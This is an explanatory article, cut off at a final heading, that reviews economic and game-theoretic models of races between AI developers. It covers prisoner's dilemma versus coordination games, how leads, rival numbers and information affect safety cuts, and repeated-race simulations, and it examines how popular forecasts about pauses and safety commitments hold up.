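# What Models of AI Development Races Predict, and How the Predictions Have Fared

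## What a race model is and what it can predict

A race model is a mathematical account of rivals who each choose how fast or how safely to work, given what the others do. In AI race models, the rivals are usually developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, but in some models they are governments. Economists, philosophers and game theorists have been writing these models for about a decade. Nearly all of the models assume that a developer gains by getting ahead and that haste makes a disaster more likely. People outside universities use them to forecast whether AI companies will ever pause voluntarily, whether their safety promises will last, and whether national laws can constrain the companies.

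The heads of two AI developers described the problem publicly on January 20, 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might be good to go a little slower than he was predicting, so that society could get the change right, and that this would take coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expects faster progress, answered, "I prefer your timelines." When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement binding both sides would be very hard to enforce. According to the Forum's transcript, he added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work it out.

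Hassabis went further in another panel. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he said, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Transformer and the economists Fudenberg and Koh, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), attribute the line "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world" to Amodei. The Forum's transcript and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute it to Hassabis, who was answering the moderator's closing thought that everyone should hope for a longer wait.

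### The parts of a race model

A race model's predictions can depend on who the players are. In his answer, Amodei thought a contest between two American companies would be manageable, but one between the United States and China would be very hard to manage. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states. A result about firms may not apply to states, or the reverse, even where the mathematics would allow it, because states and firms want different things and can punish each other in different ways.

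Race models differ in the choices they give players. In the simplest models, a player chooses only between being safe and being unsafe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm sets a speed between zero and one and can change it at any moment. The model can therefore represent both a pause (a temporary stop) and pacing, which means developing more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot restart.

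A race model also has a prize, which is the market share, profit or power a developer gains by being ahead. Some models give everything to the winner. Roussel and colleagues let the winner's advantage range from 0, where finishing first confers no edge, to 1, where the winner takes all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no finishing line. For as long as the game goes on, each firm's income rises as its own capability grows and falls as its rival's grows.

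Race models usually represent danger as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent. It also matters who bears the danger. In *To regulate or not* (2019), players who skip safety procedures move faster and save money, but they alone bear the risk, so they have every reason to weigh it. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster ends the profits of both firms, but each firm counts only its own loss and not its rival's or the public's. This is the hazard externality, the danger that one developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore ignores.

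Modelers also have to decide when the danger stops. *Racing to Ruin* ties it to AI development, so a halt ends any new risk at once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger lasts as long as the best existing system is ahead of what safety research can handle, so a pause gives safety research time to catch up, but the risk continues in the meantime. People who hold these two views of AI disaster will value a pause quite differently.

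The last part of a race model is information, meaning who sees what and when. A firm that learns immediately that its rival has stopped can respond, but one that finds out months later, or sees only the products its rival has released, has to guess what the rival is doing.

An AI race model without the danger is a patent race model, which economists were building long before anyone worried about AI developers. Glenn Loury in 1979, and others over the next year, studied how the number of competing firms affects each firm's research effort, using models in which each firm decides only once how much to invest. Jennifer Reinganum in 1982 let firms vary their effort over time, but they had to fix the whole plan in advance. From 1983 Fudenberg and co-authors, and then Christopher Harris and John Vickers, let firms watch each other and respond. Their models could show a firm rushing to get in first,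 a laggard leapfrogging the leader, or a laggard giving up. AI race models use nearly all of these methods. They add a disaster that research brings closer for everyone, which raises the new question of how far the technology goes before the firms stop.

### Two games that look alike

Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium when no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched shops would drink alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and when there are several, the definition gives no way to choose among them.

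*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual case for racing as a table of payoffs, then argues against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to developer A and the second is the payoff to developer B. The numbers only rank the outcomes for each developer, so their exact sizes don't matter.

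| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it in a single round, because even a developer that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing. The players need something that changes the payoffs, such as a limit on speed that binds every developer at once, with a penalty for breaking it.

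Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut the payoff to joint racing from 2 to 1, because a rushed contest is more dangerous than its advocates admit, and the payoff to racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not come to dominate the losers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only narrowly true, because racing still never leaves A worse off. A gets 3 either way against a rival that holds back, and does better by racing against a rival that races. If the payoff to racing alone fell to 2, the game would change, because A would do better to hold back when its rival does.

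| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each player does best by matching what the other does. The game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and both players prefer the first. This is a coordination problem, also called a stag hunt, an assurance game or a trust dilemma. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) distinguishes it from a prisoner's dilemma by why players fail to cooperate. In a stag hunt they do so out of fear, while in a prisoner's dilemma greed is also a motive.

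The payoffs determine how much a developer must trust its rival before holding back is the better choice. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. In the coordination problem, holding back is worth 3p to A on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so holding back is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is still worth 3p, but racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2p + 2, which is more than 3p whatever p is.

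Fear alone can still lead a country to build a dangerous system. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) imagines a United States that expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligent system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If the United States regards both outcomes as equally ruinous, it builds. The paper nevertheless classes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, arguing that both countries would prefer that nobody build it.

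Some contests fit neither table. Roussel and colleagues find four cases for their two states, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far one state leads the other. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If it would be minor compared with the advantage of winning, racing is the only equilibrium. The other two cases are the coordination problem and a lopsided case in which the leader pauses but the laggard does not, because it sees a chance to overtake.

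Whether a race poses a dilemma also depends on the time span. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two safe players earn 1 each per round and two unsafe players earn 2 each. When an unsafe player faces a safe one, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6. A single round poses no dilemma, because two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. The dilemma appears over the whole race, when accumulated risk is counted. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, so they do worse than the safe pair once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13 percent.

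Transformer read the Davos remarks as describing a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh took them to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which makes the obstacle one of coordination. A wish that everybody would slow down fits either game, because joint restraint beats joint racing in both. The games differ in whether a developer would also stop if it knew that its rivals were stopping anyway. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis was answering almost exactly that question, whether he would support a pause if he could be sure that all his rivals were going to stop. In Transformer's version, the pause already includes every company, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely say yes to that. A chief executive on a stage also loses nothing by giving a generous answer. The remarks are therefore only weak evidence for a coordination game.

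### The popular predictions

In popular argument, people tend to skip these distinctions and make three unqualified forecasts. One is that voluntary pauses fail. In July 2026, as support for a slowdown was growing inside AI companies, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported a consensus that no lab could slow down alone. People had already made the same forecast about countries. After an October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had just announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

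Another forecast is that developers' safety commitments, their public promises to test, safeguard, delay or stop under stated conditions, will erode. The forecast goes back to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competitors choose how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes the logic as a race to the bottom, in which each firm that cuts safety encourages the others to do the same. In popular versions of the forecast, promises made while AI was weak will also give way as it grows stronger and the prize comes closer. That part does not come from the 2016 model, whose players choose only once and so have no promises that could weaken over time.

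The remaining forecast is that developers will circumvent national rules, whether by breaking them covertly, moving elsewhere, or withholding a product from the country that has the rule. Lobbying doesn't count as circumvention because it is an attempt to change the rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount one example, in which OpenAI argued that copyright restrictions would hurt America's chances against China. People also confuse this forecast with the warning that a country hands the lead to a foreign rival if it restrains its own developers, but that warning assumes the developers obey the rules.

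### Conditions and directions

"There is a race" is nearly useless as a prediction, though it seems to underlie all three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing relatively little, talent still moved between leading labs and countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. The White House had meanwhile put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. No observation could settle the disagreement, because neither side had said how much investment or secrecy makes a race. Someone who believes there is a race can cite a developer pressing on as evidence of it and explain a pause as a temporary easing.

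We also can't tell from racing alone which game the developers are playing, because joint racing is an equilibrium in both tables. A year without pauses could result from a prisoner's dilemma or from a coordination problem in which the developers trust each other too little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the case for racing may become a self-fulfilling prophecy. This can happen in the second table, where A races once its estimate of p drops below one half, and B then has good reason to race as well.

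A useful prediction specifies a condition and a direction of change, such as more of X when Y rises. Suppose developers come to see a rushed race as more dangerous, which lowers the payoff from joint racing by half a point in each table. In the coordination problem, that payoff falls from 1 to 0.5, and the probability a developer must assign to its rival holding back before it will do the same drops from one half to one third. Pauses should therefore become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff falls from 2 to 1.5, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, so behavior should not change. Observing whether pauses become more common as developers grow more worried would help show which game fits better.

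The formal model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has two main patterns of play, racing and pacing. Of these, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are at middling levels, and only pacing is when the hazard is high. Faster progress in safety research and more patience about future profits favor pacing, while a longer delay before rivals can see what a firm has built works against it. If developers showed more restraint as their work became more secret, other things being equal, that would count against the model. At middling levels of hazard, though, the model allows both patterns, so neither a race nor a pause could refute it. Testing the model is also difficult because developers act on the danger they perceive, as Roussel and colleagues point out, and nobody can measure that perception directly.

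The other two forecasts also need stated conditions. Anyone who predicts that commitments will erode has to name the cause, perhaps a rival catching up, and anyone who predicts evasion has to say when a developer would be better off leaving a country than obeying its law.

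## Why rivals cut safety: leads, number of developers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gives the simplest mathematical version of the idea that rivals cut safety to win. This technical report became the 2016 paper behind the forecast of eroding commitments. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

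A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of building a successful AI and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Only the winner builds anything, so the losers' safety levels don't affect the risk. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a successful rival is worth 1 minus the "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a team minds a rival's win. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

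### How a lead buys safety

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by a lead L, enmity is e, and the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can still win, but only by making up the lead with lower safety, so it has to go just below s − L. Winning that way is worth almost s − L to it, because a success is worth 1 and that is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Undercutting therefore pays when

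s − L > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > L/e.

The leader can take precautions up to L/e before the runner-up has a reason to undercut it. It chooses that level because more safety would lose it the race, while less would add danger when it would win anyway. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and L/e.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1, which would be worth about 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.2, also 0.1, so the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader had chosen 0.3, the runner-up could have won with a safety just under 0.2, which beats the 0.15 it would get by losing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a limiting case of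 a more general model. That version also gives the runner-up's safety, which is 0.1 in this example.

The leader is certain to win this race but faces an 80 percent chance of disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.2 and the runner-up's is 0.1. If something had bound both to full safety, the leader would still have won, and their payoffs would have been five times higher, at 1 and 0.5. The runner-up would not keep to such an arrangement voluntarily, because against a fully safe leader it could win with a safety level just under 0.9, which would give it an expected payoff above 0.5.

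In this model, precautions fall when the runner-up gets closer or losing becomes worse, not merely because AI becomes more powerful. One could test this by checking whether a leading developer loosens its safeguards as rivals catch up and tightens them as its lead grows. If a leader kept its safeguards unchanged while its lead shrank, that would count against the model, unless the lead stayed larger than the enmity throughout. Nobody has a scale for measuring enmity, so the formula is more useful for predicting whether precautions will rise or fall than how strong they will be.

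Enmity is also the part of the formula that people can most easily change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a financial method, in which firms agree beforehand that the winner will give part of its prize to good causes. Suppose both firms in the example pledge half the prize, and each values donated money half as much as money it wins and keeps. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 and the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Even after the donation, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.225, and the runner-up's rises from 0.1 to 0.15. The weak point is enforcement, because a firm that has just won such a race might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

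### More rivals

In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the leader's average lead. The average lead over the second-best team is a third of the whole range of capability with two teams and a sixth with five.

Extra teams are also dangerous when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', but for a different reason. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of overtaking by the same amount however many rivals it has. The added danger harms the team only if it wins, and it wins less often with more rivals, so it has more reason to cut safety as the number of teams grows.

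The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas, assuming an enmity of 1 and a range of capability twice as wide as the range of safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams lowers the risk of disaster in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The weak teams are then the ones that cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. With an enmity of 0.5 and a range of capability six times as wide as the range of safety, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to about 0.5 percent.

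Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a crowded race is more dangerous, but in their model firms divide limited money and computing power between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to be disastrous. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the industry moves faster and less safely.

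Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms race to AGI even though each expects a net loss from reaching it. As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 20, doom would mean a loss of 100 for each firm, and the chance of doom is 5 percent, so each firm's expected loss from doom is 5. With two equal firms, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 10, and expects to gain 5 overall. With ten firms, each firm's chance of the prize is worth only 2, so it expects to lose 3. But a firm that quits gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the danger from the other nine. If quitting lowers the chance of doom only to 4.5 percent, the firm would expect to lose 4.5, so it does better by staying in.

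UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, presents this as an explanation for why AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. The explanation is possible, but executives would also behave this way if they believed their own company would be more careful than its rivals.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI in a concentrated industry but make it less safe. Whether today's industry is above or below the critical number depends on how firms weigh the prize against doom, which nobody outside the firms can observe.

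A year before the joint paper, Polborn, one of its three co-authors, published a model with the opposite result on the number of developers in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In this model, each player chooses how powerful its technology becomes. If any player exceeds an unknown threshold of power, everyone is destroyed. Otherwise the players compete with what they have built, and those with more powerful technology have a better chance of winning.

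In that model, a single developer is safest, two are the most dangerous, and adding more reduces the danger. With N equal developers, the benefit of building something slightly more powerful is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The benefit falls because a small increase in power is unlikely to change who wins in a large field. By Polborn's equilibrium condition, however, two developers are the most dangerous only if the most reckless one gains less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. If it gains more, three are more dangerous than two.

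These results differ because the models differ on whether a reckless developer can cause harm even if it loses. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues it can't, so a developer in a crowded race risks little by being reckless. In Polborn's it can, so crowding reduces what a developer gains from recklessness but barely changes the harm it risks. Polborn's model is closer to how AI companies compete, since they sell products side by side and any of those products might cause harm. The Armstrong model fits better if the contest ends when the first company reaches some threshold. Anyone who forecasts that a new entrant will make AI development more dangerous is implicitly taking a position on which model fits.

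Polborn also finds that all players end up equally reckless, even if some fear catastrophe far more than others. A more cautious player can loosen its restrictions to match the most reckless one without adding any danger, and doing so improves its chance of winning. The player that values winning most therefore determines how cautious everyone can be. If winning depends strongly enough on power, everyone drops all restrictions, even when the prize is trivial compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

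### When a promise to go slower pays

A firm that slows down gives up some of its chance of winning. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it can sometimes still benefit overall from a credible commitment to slow down, because its rivals respond by slowing down too, which reduces the danger to all of them. If rivals expected the firm to speed up again, they would have no reason to change their own plans.

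Armstrong and colleagues do not consider commitments, but their model can show roughly when one would benefit the leader. The leader with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 gets 0.2 by racing. If it instead commits irrevocably to full safety before the runner-up chooses, the runner-up wins with a safety just under 0.9, since it has no reason to take more risk than it needs to. The leader then loses the race but gets half of 0.9, or 0.45, which is more than twice the 0.2 it gets by racing.

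At an enmity of 0.9 the same commitment is a mistake, because the leader gets 0.09 by committing and 0.11 by racing. A close third team can also make it a mistake. Suppose enmity is 0.5 again and a third team is only 0.02 behind the runner-up. If the leader commits to going slower, the other two race each other, the runner-up wins with a safety of 0.04, and the leader gets 0.02. In this model, a commitment to go slower is most attractive to a firm that doesn't much mind losing and has only one serious rival.

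A firm that can't gain by committing alone may still want a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, says companies may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to trade safety for speed. A company's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it would slow down without it. The economists also find that private competitors could become more cautious if a publicly supported developer that puts safety ahead of speed entered the race. This is an exception to their general result that more firms mean more danger, because the effect of a new firm also depends on how it behaves.

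### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* makes the surprising claim that information about capabilities raises the risk of disaster. In the table above, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's face no risk, but the chance of disaster rises to 42 percent once all capabilities are public. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, but two teams that learn they are nearly level know that a small cut in safety could decide the result.

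The report's abstract says that danger increases the more teams know, which is a stronger claim than its formulas support. In the model, knowing nothing is never more dangerous than knowing something, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a range of capability half as wide as the range of safety, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows anything, 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 67 percent if everything is public.

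Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the result also depends on how much luck there is in research. In the older model, the team with the higher score always wins. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and the one with the higher score is only more likely to win. They call the strength of the link between score and winning "decisiveness". With a score advantage of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65 percent at 6, and over 99 percent at 50.

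In their model, when capabilities become public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. When small advantages are decisive, the danger from close races is larger, so public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge. When luck matters more, a nearly level state gains little by cutting corners, and public knowledge is safer. In the high-enmity case they plot, public knowledge becomes riskier once decisiveness exceeds about 6. Fudenberg and Koh also find that transparency helps in their model, where firms can respond to each other.

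Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with two Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up a race it seemed to be losing. The United States could not check the claim, believed it was behind and built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed Soviet progress and led President Eisenhower to give priority to an American satellite program he had allowed to fall behind.

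These cases are suggestive, but they don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations. A failed satellite launch also doesn't threaten both rivals the way the disaster in the model does.

Decisiveness may also help explain why safety would weaken as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results in open journals. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the American and British governments to see that effort would bring results, and funding rose sharply. The United States later went ahead with the first nuclear test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AI research is similarly becoming more predictable, the model implies that developers will give up more safety for speed,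 even if their leads and their feelings about each other have not changed. However, states in the model choose only once, so this inference compares separate races at low and high decisiveness rather than following one race over time.

### Where the assumptions matter

The most restrictive assumption in these models is that all teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues defend this by saying that teams might reach the same equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety slightly in response to the others. But teams that can see each other's cuts could also threaten to retaliate, or could restore their precautions if a rival did the same, and the models exclude both possibilities.

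In Polborn's model, maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by being careful when everyone else is reckless. Safer equilibria can also exist, and if the players move in turn rather than simultaneously, only the safest equilibrium remains. Moving in turn doesn't help when the contest is so decisive that maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium.

Adding time to a model can also reverse the effect of a lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, models states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader. But according to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high, whereas the lead-over-enmity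 formula implies that a wider gap makes it safer.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) drop the assumption of a single winner as well as that of a single choice. Two firms decide whether to release an AI product now or later. The early firm gets a larger share of the market, but the other can still sell. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that waits can run its own tests, which are less reliable than a release, and can learn from what happens to its rival, because the two products are likely to share flaws.

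Competition can push the firms to release too early or too late. If being early is valuable and private testing works well, both may release too early. If private testing is poor and the products are similar, each firm would rather let the other release first and discover any harm, so they may release later than would maximize their joint profits. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late, until neither would release early even if they coordinated. A developer that holds back a product may therefore be letting a competitor take the risk, which outsiders can mistake for restraint. The model concerns products that a firm can withdraw, so it applies less well to a disaster that nobody could reverse.

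A race with several survivors isn't necessarily safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the loser's safety counts for up to half of the total. Each state's precautions still lower its chance of winning by as much as before, but now affect only part of the danger. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and enmity is 0.5, giving the loser's safety equal weight reduces the safety each state chooses by a quarter, unless the state would otherwise have been fully safe. At an enmity of 1, the reduction is half.

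The remaining assumption is that safety always slows development. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the older model, objected that an AI needs some safety to be effective in the real world at all. Stafford and colleagues build a version of this into their model by treating safety and research progress as complementary. If the objection is right, rivals would compete to supply the kinds of safety that make a product work, such as reliability, and would feel pressure to cut precautions that customers don't notice. A developer's overall safety spending could then rise during a race while its protection against catastrophe weakened. Testing the forecast would require looking separately at measures that delay a release without making the product more useful, such as long evaluations before launch or a promise to stop at a certain level of danger.

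In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan treats underinvestment in safety as a familiar way that competition adds to the danger, and tries to estimate how large the effect is.

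## Repeated races, and experiments with people and language models

Models in which developers choose only once leave out the threat of retaliation, which might keep real developers careful. In *To regulate or not*, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts modelled a race in which two developers choose repeatedly. In their model, retaliation helps protect safety when the prize is far away but not when it is close. Researchers have since had people, and later language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), play a version of this race.

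### The repeated game

In each round, both developers choose to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer takes one step toward the prize and pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and takes s steps, where s is greater than 1. Both also sell what they have built so far, and they divide a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, and developers that finish together split it.

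The authors mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. Two safe developers each get half the market, worth 2, and pay 1 for safety, leaving each with 1. If only one is unsafe, it accounts for 1.5 of the combined speed of 2.5, so it gets 60 percent of the market, or 2.4. Its safe rival gets 1.6 and pays 1 for safety, leaving 0.6. Two unsafe developers get 2 each.

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
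| **A is safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A is unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Being unsafe earns a developer 1.4 more per round than being safe, whatever its rival does. The only disadvantage is the risk of a setback, in which the developer loses everything it has earned, including the prize. The probability of a setback is p for a developer that is unsafe in every round, and p/2 for one that is unsafe in half of them.

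In one of the paper's examples, a prize of 10,000 is 100 steps away and p is 60 percent. Two safe developers finish in 100 rounds and split the prize, which gives each of them 50 per round, or 51 with market income. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, averaging 152.4 per round. The 60 percent chance of losing everything reduces that to 61. Two unsafe developers average 77 each before accounting for the risk and 30.8 after. The table below compares these payoffs with those in a race where the same prize is a million steps away.

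| Average payoff per round at a 60% setback risk | Prize 100 steps away | Prize 1,000,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against a safe rival | 51 | 1.005 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 61 | 0.966 |
| Unsafe against an unsafe rival | 30.8 | 0.803 |

With the prize close, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both developers end up with 30.8 when they could have had 51.

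### When unsafe play wins

Han and his co-authors model a population of 100 players who meet in pairs and tend to copy anyone who earns more, rather than assuming that developers work out an equilibrium. In a large population of this kind, safe play spreads more easily than unsafe play if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to play safe or unsafe.

When the prize is large and close, market income barely matters, and the outcome depends on two thresholds for p. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 when the speed advantage s is 1.5. Safe play spreads if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 0.78 for the same s. Between these thresholds, unsafe play takes over even though everyone would earn more if everyone were safe. A bigger speed advantage raises both thresholds, to 0.67 and 0.89 when s is 3.

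The payoffs also imply that this middle range contains two games. Up to a risk of 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. From 0.67 to 0.78 they have a coordination problem, in which a developer would be safe if it were sure its rival would be too, but prefers to be unsafe if its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

When the setback risk is below 0.33, the authors consider unsafe development beneficial and advise against restraining it. That advice depends on two features of the model. First, "social welfare" in the paper means the developers' average payoff, so harm to the public doesn't count. Second, payoffs are averaged per round, so two unsafe developers score higher because they finish in two-thirds of the time. Over the whole race, two safe developers earn 5,100 each, and two unsafe ones earn 5,133 each before accounting for the risk. Measured by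 these totals, a setback risk of 1 percent is enough to make safety better for both.

In another version, a disaster also wipes out the safe rival's earnings, and the thresholds for a close prize stay the same. This is weaker support than it appears, because a safe developer that is losing to an unsafe one earns only 0.6 per round, so a disaster can take little from it.

Adding developers widens the harmful range. With five teams, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones. This result from the repeated race matches that of Armstrong and colleagues but contradicts Polborn's finding that races with many teams are usually safer than races with two.

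### Why a distant prize is different

The simplest way to retaliate is to start safe and then copy whatever the rival did in the previous round. This strategy can sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't help when the prize is close, as Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) also report in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. An unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round. The copier then matches the rival's speed but never makes up the half step, so the rival takes the whole prize.

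If the prize is a million steps away, it adds only a hundredth of a point per round, so payoffs depend mostly on market income. At a 60 percent risk, a developer facing a safe rival now gets 1.005 by being safe and 0.966 by being unsafe. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, even though the danger and the advantage of speed are unchanged. Copying also works better, because the copier loses a little income in one round and then denies its rival the larger market share for the rest of the race.

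Inspections also deter unsafe development more when the prize is distant. In the model, an unsafe developer that gets caught loses its market income for that round. If it is racing a safe rival for a close prize, that loss is 2.4, compared with the 150 the prize is worth to it. When the prize is distant, almost all of the developer's payoff comes from market income, so frequent detection can make safety the better choice.

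The paper concludes that in a long race with moderate risk, governments may need to encourage risk-taking. With no inspections, copiers hold out against unsafe players once the risk passes 25 percent, but two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones until the risk reaches 50 percent. The gap between those figures comes from the payoff formula, which oddly exempts a copier facing an unsafe rival from the setback risk, even though the copier is unsafe in every round but the first. The gap disappears in the paper's version where a disaster hits both players equally.

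The contrast between near and distant prizes implies that developers will cut more corners when they believe a decisive prize is close. If companies kept or strengthened their safeguards as they came to expect powerful AI sooner, that would count against the model. But as with decisiveness, the model compares separate races, so it doesn't show that any one company's promises will weaken as the prize approaches.

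In the basic model, every player is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the players on networks instead. On a grid where each player faces four neighbors, the results hardly changed. On networks where a few players have many connections and most have few, unsafe play fell in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected participants. It is unclear how far this result applies to real AI development, because the simulations had between 100 and about 1,000 players and only a handful of companies build the most capable AI.

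### Pledges backed by sanctions

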